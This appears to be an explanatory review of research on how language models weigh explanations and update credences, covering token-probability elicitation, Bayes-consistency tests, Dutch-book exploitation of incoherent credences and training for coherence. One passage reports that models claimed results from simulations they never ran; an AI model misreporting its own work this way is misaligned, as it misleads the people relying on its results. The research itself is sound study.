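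The blog post *Is it reasoning or just a fixed bias* reports signs that language models choose between explanations out of fixed habit. The models were given problems adapted from InAbHyD, some requiring one step of reasoning and others two. For most models, the accuracies on the two kinds added up to roughly 100%, as they would with a fixed habit. For example, a model that chose the two-step answer 70% of the time, whatever the evidence, would get 70% of the two-step problems right and 30% of the one-step problems. A model that responded to the evidence could do well on both. The post is its author's first in the field, so other researchers should repeat the test before anyone relies on the result. Still, the result challenges the models' reasoning more directly than the observation that they predict words.

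Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, argues that models favour lovely explanations over likely ones because developers train them to produce text that people find compelling. In his two experimental tasks, models proposed changes to a system and gave coherent explanations of why the changes should work. In the first task, they tried to improve a compiler's output but could observe little of what determined it. Their changes succeeded more often than their explanations were accurate, by 31 percentage points. In the second, they adjusted the settings of a machine learning system and could observe much more. There the gap was 30 points in the other direction, because they often diagnosed a problem correctly but failed to fix it.

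The compiler results show that a coherent explanation can be wrong even when an action based on it works. In the second task, the models often explained the system correctly when they had informative data, which is evidence against a general preference for loveliness. With the compiler, they may have lacked the information to do better. Neither task required the models to choose between a lovely explanation and a more probable one.

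Other results count against the claim. If simplicity makes an explanation lovely, the models in the tests by Sun and Saparov and by Batzoglou weren't producing lovely explanations, because they added unnecessary hypotheses and exceptions. In 2024, Dhairya Dalal and colleagues had language models write an explanation for each of two possible answers to a question about causes. They scored the explanations for consistency, simplicity, coherence and expressed uncertainty. The better-scoring explanation belonged to the right answer up to 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so loveliness was a fairly good guide to likeliness in that test. Chacón Sartori's claim would be more plausible if "lovely" meant fluent and detailed, and new versions of the Linda problem could test the claim in that sense.

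## How language models change their credences, and how far they can be exploited

A language model can pick the right explanation and still give it the wrong probability. Suppose a technician gives a model the prior probability of each pump fault, the likelihood of the symptoms under each fault, and the symptoms observed. The correct credence that the bearing is worn is then 0.63. To test whether the model conditionalizes, a tester has to ask for its credence, and the answer depends on how the tester asks.

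### Reading a credence from a model

A tester can ask the model for a probability, read the probabilities it assigns to tokens (words or pieces of words), or ask the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer.

Counting a model's answers and reading its token probabilities should agree if the model answers immediately, because it samples its answers from those probabilities. The two measures can differ if the model reasons first. Suppose 70 of 100 written chains of reasoning conclude that the bearing is at fault. Counting gives 0.7, but at the end of any one of those 70 chains the model may assign "bearing" a token probability of 0.99, because the preceding reasoning supports that answer. A stated probability is also generated text, and the model may write "75%" partly because people often do.

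Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, compared the three methods on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. In one test, they gave the models "coincidental" evidence, which gave the right answer but based it on a guess or a vague memory. Confidence rose slightly when measured by token probability or by counting, but stated confidence did not change significantly, so whether the models appeared to update depended on the method.

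A model's credence in a claim can also depend on how the question is worded. In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) gives a reason to expect this of any system that learns to predict text. Suppose that when a pump fails, mechanics, who write in slang, usually blame the bearings, and engineers, who write formally, usually blame the filter. "Bearing" is then a more probable answer to a question in slang than to the same question in formal English. Both probabilities may be correct predictions of what people write, but they are inconsistent as credences about the same pump. In Dragonevskiy's simplest case, a perfect predictor gives a claim a probability of 0.8 in one style and 0.2 in another. Training on more text of the same kind wouldn't remove the difference, because the predictions are already correct.

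The measurement can also fail. In one of Dragonevskiy's runs, the letter for one answer was also the first token of the Russian word for "true". This reversed the recorded answers, and he had to discard the run.

### Comparing updates with the model's own likelihoods

A tester who doesn't know a model's prior can elicit the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior separately and check whether they satisfy Bayes' theorem. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) does this with token probabilities. In one example, the probabilities the model assigns to "William Shakespeare" and "Jane Austen" after "My favourite author is" give the ratio of the priors. If the text first says that the speaker prefers reading social observers, the new probabilities of the two names give the ratio of the posteriors. The likelihoods are the probabilities the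 model assigns to the remark about social observers after each author's name.

For each pair of hypotheses, Bayes' rule requires

log(posterior ratio) − log(prior ratio) = log(likelihood ratio).

The left side is the observed update and the right side is the expected one. The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the two, calculated here over 6,460 combinations of hypotheses, evidence and preceding conversation. The gradient is the average change in the observed update per unit of expected update. Both equal 1 for perfect conditionalization.

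| Model | Coefficient | Gradient | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 0.14 billion parameters | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Pythia, 12 billion | 0.681 | 0.396 | 73.7% |
| Falcon 3, 10 billion | 0.688 | 0.352 | 74.3% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, 15 billion | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Larger models generally had higher correlation coefficients. But a correlation doesn't show whether updates are consistently too large or too small. A model that always moved its log odds by 1.5 times the right amount would have a perfect coefficient and a gradient of 1.5. The gradient is therefore more informative about explanationist updating. When the pump program adds its bonus and moves from 0.3 to 0.75 for the bearing, its log odds move about 1.4 times as far as they should.

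Every model that Imran and colleagues tested had a gradient below 1, so on average the models updated too little. An agent with the Llama model's gradient would respond to the pump's symptoms by raising its credence in the bearing hypothesis from 0.3 to about 0.45, instead of to 0.63. Some of the shortfall may come from noise, because scattered data flatten a regression line. The Llama model's updates had a correlation of 0.739 with the expected updates, so its gradient would have been only 0.74 even if both had varied equally widely.

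Imran and colleagues couldn't fully explain the small updates, but found that the gradient was lower when the evidence was less probable text. The probability of a sentence depends on its phrasing as well as the fact it reports, so these likelihoods may not be the ones the model uses when it predicts an author. The study also covers only models that weren't trained as assistants and have no more than about 15 billion parameters.

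### Good, bad and irrelevant evidence

Kim, Kim and Thorne used a simpler standard, checking only whether the models' confidence moved in the right direction. They asked the models questions from science, trivia and school arithmetic, first without evidence and then with various kinds of evidence. Correct supporting evidence raised confidence in every comparison.

Irrelevant and misleading text also changed the models' confidence, sometimes in the wrong direction. Irrelevant passages lowered GPT-3.5's average stated confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71. On arithmetic problems, misleading explanations raised it from 0.74 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. GPT-4o responded more sensibly to misleading explanations on the same kind of problem. Its confidence fell from 0.92 to 0.88, though it was right only 16.5% of the time.

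These results are weaker evidence against the models than they appear, because each model stated its confidence in whichever answer it gave. If a false explanation leads a model to change its answer from 36 to 42, its confidence before and after concerns two different hypotheses. Becoming confident in 42 is a mistake about arithmetic, but it might be a reasonable response to a source the model treats as reliable. A stricter test would measure the model's confidence in 36 both before and after the explanation. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are also several generations old, and the arithmetic problems they got wrong here are easy for a model that reasons before it answers.

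### Credences that drift without evidence

If an agent expects its credence to be higher tomorrow, it should raise the credence today. An agent that conditionalizes has a present credence equal to the average of its possible future credences, weighted by how probable it considers each. Mathematicians call this the martingale property. Before the draw from Pettigrew's urn, for example, the agent expects its credence in H1 to become 2/3 or 1/3 with equal probability, which averages to its current credence of 1/2.

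Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested this property by having a model answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly while it could see its earlier answers. The model received no outside evidence, so the average probability of each answer should have stayed the same. With Llama-3.1-8B, the averages drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. The drift was much smaller when the researchers first showed the model five answers it had given independently.

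A model's answers can settle down without being accurate. On a set of common-sense questions, one model was right 78% of the time when asked once. When it answered repeatedly without starting from independent answers, the average of its answers was right only 50% of the time.

An agent can also have the martingale property and update badly. Suppose a model picks the bearing with probability 0.63, then becomes certain of whatever it picked. Its expected credence in the bearing is 0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 0 = 0.63, so it passes the martingale test even though it treats its own guess as proof. The explanationist agent in Pettigrew's urn example passes too. At c = 0.5, its credence in H1 becomes 5/6 or 1/6 with equal probability, which averages to its prior of 1/2. So the test can reveal a failure to conditionalize, but passing it doesn't rule out an explanatory bonus.

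### Updating when the tester supplies the numbers

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, removed uncertainty about priors by stating them in the prompt. They generated fictional worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. The model received the prior probability of each class, the distributions that determined the experimental results, and the results so far. It then had to give a posterior for every class and choose the next experiment. They ran 40 of these investigations and compared the model's credences with those Bayes' rule required.

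None of the five models updated accurately when it had to answer without reasoning first. The newer ones often identified the most probable protein but gave it too much or too little probability. Their average credence in the true class ended at least 30 percentage points below that of a Bayesian program that chose its own experiments.

Three of the models could also reason before answering, and when they did, their posteriors were almost exact. Gemma-4-31B matched the Bayesian program throughout, and the remaining mistakes were mostly arithmetic errors. A harder version of the task had no exact formula for the likelihoods. Gemini-2.5-Pro identified simulation as the right method, but the models reported results from simulations they had never run. When the researchers let Gemini run Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the Bayesian program.

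Filbry and colleagues also had the models play Twenty Questions about animals. They supplied no likelihoods, so they compared each model's posterior with the one implied by its own judgments of how well each answer fitted each animal. With reasoning, Gemma-4-31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions.

The protein task shows that a model can conditionalize when someone asks for a posterior and provides every number. But when a technician types "motor hot, flow low, what's wrong?", the model has to supply its own priors and likelihoods, and may not calculate a posterior at all. For the pump program, it is probably safest to have the model write and run the Bayesian calculation, so that an engineer can inspect the numbers that went into it.

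### The largest sure profit

A bookmaker can find fault with a set of credences without knowing the right answer. Suppose exactly one of two things, the bearing or the clog, is the cause, and a model gives the bearing a probability of 0.6 in one chat and the clog 0.5 in another. The bookmaker sells the model tickets that each pay $1 if the named cause is the real one. He can sell one dollar's worth in total, divided however he likes.

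| Tickets sold | He receives | Profit if bearing | Profit if clog | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bearing | $0.60 | −$0.40 | $0.60 | −$0.40 |
| 0.7 bearing, 0.3 clog | $0.57 | −$0.13 | $0.27 | −$0.13 |
| 0.5 bearing, 0.5 clog | $0.55 | $0.05 | $0.05 | $0.05 |

The even split is the best he can do. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a linear program, a standard method of optimization, to find the best combination for any number of related events. If the model's credence in event i is pᵢ, the program chooses stakes bᵢ to maximize the smallest possible value of

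b₁(x₁ − p₁) + b₂(x₂ − p₂) + …,

where xᵢ is 1 if event i happens and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake means selling a ticket, and the sizes of the stakes can add up to at most 1. The largest sure profit also equals the smallest correction that makes the credences coherent. Here, changing them to 0.55 and 0.45 moves each by 0.05. If the credences are already coherent, the profit is zero.

Andrews and Sarkar asked 15 models about the next day's return on a stock, given its previous 60 daily returns. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events that these ranges define, such as "the return falls in the lowest range" or "the return falls in one of the two middle ranges". They asked each question in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

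The average sure profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B, an openly available model from 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216, though the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate. 95% of GPT-OSS-120B's answers were identical in all five repetitions, so randomness doesn't explain its incoherence.

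An exploiter's profits rose when the questions were more logically connected. Adding questions about pairs of stocks, such as whether both would be in the lowest range, raised GPT-OSS-120B's average loss by another 0.24 cents. A larger set of questions can only give an exploiter more opportunities, so Andrews and Sarkar also compared sets of equal size. Losses were again higher when the events were more closely linked.

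Irrelevant remarks had a larger effect. The researchers added notes to the question, saying for example that the user had drunk coffee that morning or that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes increased the sure profit, and the worst raised it about tenfold. The largest increases came from notes saying that the user felt optimistic about the stock, or that the user knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of "around 70%".

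A number like that could make a model's answers incoherent by pulling them all towards it. Suppose a model would give an event 0.6 and its complement 0.4, and the remark moves each answer a fifth of the way to 0.7. The answers become 0.62 and 0.46, which add up to 1.08 and let an exploiter make 4 cents per dollar. If the user's hunch were evidence for the event, it should have lowered the probability of the complement.

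Giving GPT-OSS-120B a table of how often past returns had fallen in each range reduced its losses, but giving it instructions for counting the returns or a news headline about the company increased them.

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost disappeared. Filbry and colleagues found the same pattern with 30 sets of questions about future events. They checked three requirements: the probabilities of exclusive and exhaustive outcomes must sum to 1, a film can't be more likely to score at least 95% than at least 90%, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When asked the questions in separate chats, the models usually violated these requirements in more than half of the cases. In a single chat, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma-4-31B.

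The models can evidently make their credences agree when these appear together, but this is little protection against an exploiter, who can open as many chats as he likes. Filbry and colleagues recommend storing an agent's credences explicitly so that they stay consistent across conversations.

### Bets before and after the evidence

All these books are synchronic. The chats may take place at different times, but the model learns nothing relevant between them, so the exploiter profits only from credences that conflict on the same evidence. A diachronic book would exploit how the model responds to new evidence.

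A tester could build such a test from Pettigrew's urn. In one chat, the tester asks what the model would pay for a ticket on H1 that it can return for a refund unless the ball is violet. In another, the tester reports a violet ball and asks for the model's credence in H1. The tester then does the same for H2 and a green ball. If the model prices a $6 ticket at $4 beforehand and $5 afterwards, whichever colour comes up, an exploiter can make the sure profit Lewis described. A second copy of the model makes this easier, because the exploiter can use it to see the later prices before placing the first bet.

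Neither Andrews and Sarkar nor Filbry and colleagues build a diachronic book. The inaccurate posteriors in the protein task suggest that one might succeed against models that don't reason first, but they don't prove it, because the researchers didn't ask the models for conditional prices before the evidence arrived. If a model would have quoted the same wrong number beforehand, its two prices would match and Lewis's book would fail, as it does against Douven's alternative prior. To actually lose, the model would also have to bet at its stated credences and take each bet without looking ahead.

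### Telling explanation apart from other errors

Neither kind of Dutch book shows why a model is incoherent. The remark about the phone battery makes credences exploitable even though no explanation is involved. Conversely, an agent that gives the bonus only to complete stories has coherent credences at any one time, so the linear program would find nothing to exploit.

Overconfidence in the best explanation doesn't show that a model uses inference to the best explanation either. Suppose a model reports about 0.8 for the bearing instead of 0.63. It may have added a bonus, but it would get the same answer by ignoring the priors and comparing only the likelihoods, 0.60 and 0.15. To tell the two apart, a tester has to show that the error depends on how good the explanation is.

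Douven draws this distinction for people, and gives two examples of errors that do suggest reasoning from explanations. Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie found that mock jurors were more inclined to convict when the order of the evidence made it easier to construct a story of the crime. Bénédicte Bes and colleagues found that participants given both causal information and correlations based their probability judgments on the causal information and ignored the correlations.

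The urn experiment behind Douven's proportional rules comes closer to isolating the bonus. Schupbach ran it with 26 participants, and *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism* (Douven and Schupbach, 2015) describes their later re-analysis of the data. After each of ten draws, participants rated both urns as explanations and estimated the probability that the balls came from the urn with 30 black balls rather than the one with 15. They knew the contents of both urns and that a fair coin had chosen between them, so each estimate had a correct answer, such as 2/3 after one black ball and 0.81 after two black balls.

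Douven and Schupbach then tried to predict the participants' estimates. The correct probabilities alone accounted for 83% of the variation, and adding the ratings raised this to 90%. If the participants had conditionalized and made only random errors, the ratings should have added nothing.

This is good evidence that the participants didn't conditionalize exactly, but weaker evidence that their judgments about explanation were the cause. Each participant gave both the ratings and the estimates, moments apart. Someone who overestimated the chance of one urn for any reason would probably also have rated it a better explanation.

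Their second analysis avoids this problem by replacing the ratings with formulas for explanatory power. But if the researchers calculated these from the original priors and all the draws, the formulas only restate the correct probability in another form. The two urns had equal priors, so if q is the correct probability of an urn after the draws so far, p(E | H)/p(E) equals 2q, Good's measure is ln(2q), and Popper's is (2q − 1)/(2q + 1). Adding these measures lets the prediction follow a curve instead of a straight line. A curve could fit better simply because people revise their credences too little, as Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards found in similar experiments in 1966.

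The urn experiment would be inexpensive to run on a language model. The tester should change the published numbers, in case the model has seen them, and ask for the ratings and the probabilities in separate chats, so that one answer doesn't influence the other. Trying several wordings and ways of eliciting answers would show whether a result depended on the format. The tester should also run the model with and without reasoning, since a model that reasons may just calculate the answer.

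Separate chats still wouldn't show whether the ratings influence the credences or the reverse. To find out, the tester has to change the explanation while keeping the probabilities fixed. For the pump, one prompt could say that worn bearings produce the symptoms 60% of the time because friction heats the motor and slows the pump, and that clogs produce them 15% of the time for unknown reasons. Another prompt could give the same percentages but a mechanism only for the clog. The correct credence in the bearing is 0.63 in both cases, but a model that favoured mechanisms would report a higher credence with the first prompt. A third prompt, with an equally long but irrelevant detail about the bearing, would test whether the extra words were responsible, which the results with coffee and phone batteries make a real possibility.

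Nobody appears to have published either test on a language model. The closest work, *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (Dalal et al., 2024), tests whether good explanations tend to be true. It does not establish whether they make a model overconfident.

### Training models to be coherent

In a 2026 *Nature Communications* paper on "Bayesian teaching", Linlu Qiu and colleagues tried to teach language models by example how to update. The models recommended flights to a simulated user over several rounds and had to infer the user's preferences from earlier choices. Without special training, they improved little after the first round. Training them to imitate a Bayesian program, including the wrong guesses it made when it had little information about the user, worked better than training them on the correct answers. The improvement carried over to hotel recommendations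 and online shopping, neither of which was in the training data.

That is encouraging evidence of transfer, though all three tasks involve inferring someone's preferences from their choices. The models also learned to imitate the program's recommendations, and a model can recommend the best flight without accurate credences. In Pettigrew's urn example, a student that copied a Bayesian's best guesses would learn to say H1 after every violet ball, whether the right credence in H1 was 2/3 or 5/6.

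Kim, Lee and colleagues trained models to reduce the drift in their repeated answers by making the early probabilities match the later ones. They trained only on common-sense questions, but drift also fell on science questions and on a general knowledge test. The effect on calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, was mixed. On the common-sense questions, the trained Llama model had a calibration error of 0.07 when it started from five independent answers, compared with 0.11 when the original model answered once. On the science questions, the trained model did worse than the original if it started from one answer and better if it started from five. This training makes a model's probabilities more stable but doesn't teach it how to respond to evidence.

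Dragonevskiy used Dutch books as a training signal. A simulated trader bets against the model's credences, and the model receives a penalty equal to the trader's guaranteed profit. The trader looks for a statement and its negation whose probabilities don't sum to 1, and for claims to which the model assigns different probabilities in two question formats.

The penalty alone nearly eliminated the losses on negations, but half of the runs ended in useless credences. Some models gave everything a probability of 0.5, which is coherent but uninformative, and others became extremely confident regardless of whether the claims were true. Dragonevskiy then added a Brier penalty on claims with known answers. The results below are averages from ten runs of each kind of training on the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5.

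| | Before training | Trained on facts only | Trained with trader and Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure profit, statement and negation | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.0015 |
| Sure profit, two question formats | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.041 |
| Sure profit, chains of comparisons | 0.0036 | 0.020 | 0.0015 |
| Accuracy on new facts | 55% | 83% | 85% |

The trader never bet on chains of comparisons (if A is higher than B and B is higher than C, then A is higher than C), so the improvement on them is a modest transfer to a new kind of logic. The trader didn't bet on conjunctions either, and in the runs without the Brier penalty they ended no more coherent than before training. In a second model, Phi-3.5, the training also reduced losses on a phrasing of negation it hadn't included, from 0.126 to 0.005. To separate the effects of the two penalties, Dragonevskiy trained some models with the Brier penalty alone.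 This more than halved the losses on negations but didn't reduce the losses between formats, so the lower losses between formats came from the trader.

The method was less reliable on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, where one run in four collapsed to near-chance accuracy. Four later runs with adjusted settings avoided this, but four runs are too few to show that the new settings reliably prevent it. Even before training, the larger model was nearly certain about almost everything, so some of its apparent coherence was only uniform confidence. The work has a single author and no outside peer review, and its test questions came mostly from the same templates as its training questions.

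The trader also places all its bets at once, so it can't penalize a model for updating badly. An agent that gives its bonus only to complete stories would lose nothing to this trader, so training against the trader wouldn't remove the bonus. To remove it, the trader would have to buy tickets before the evidence arrives and sell them back afterwards, as Lewis's exploiter does.
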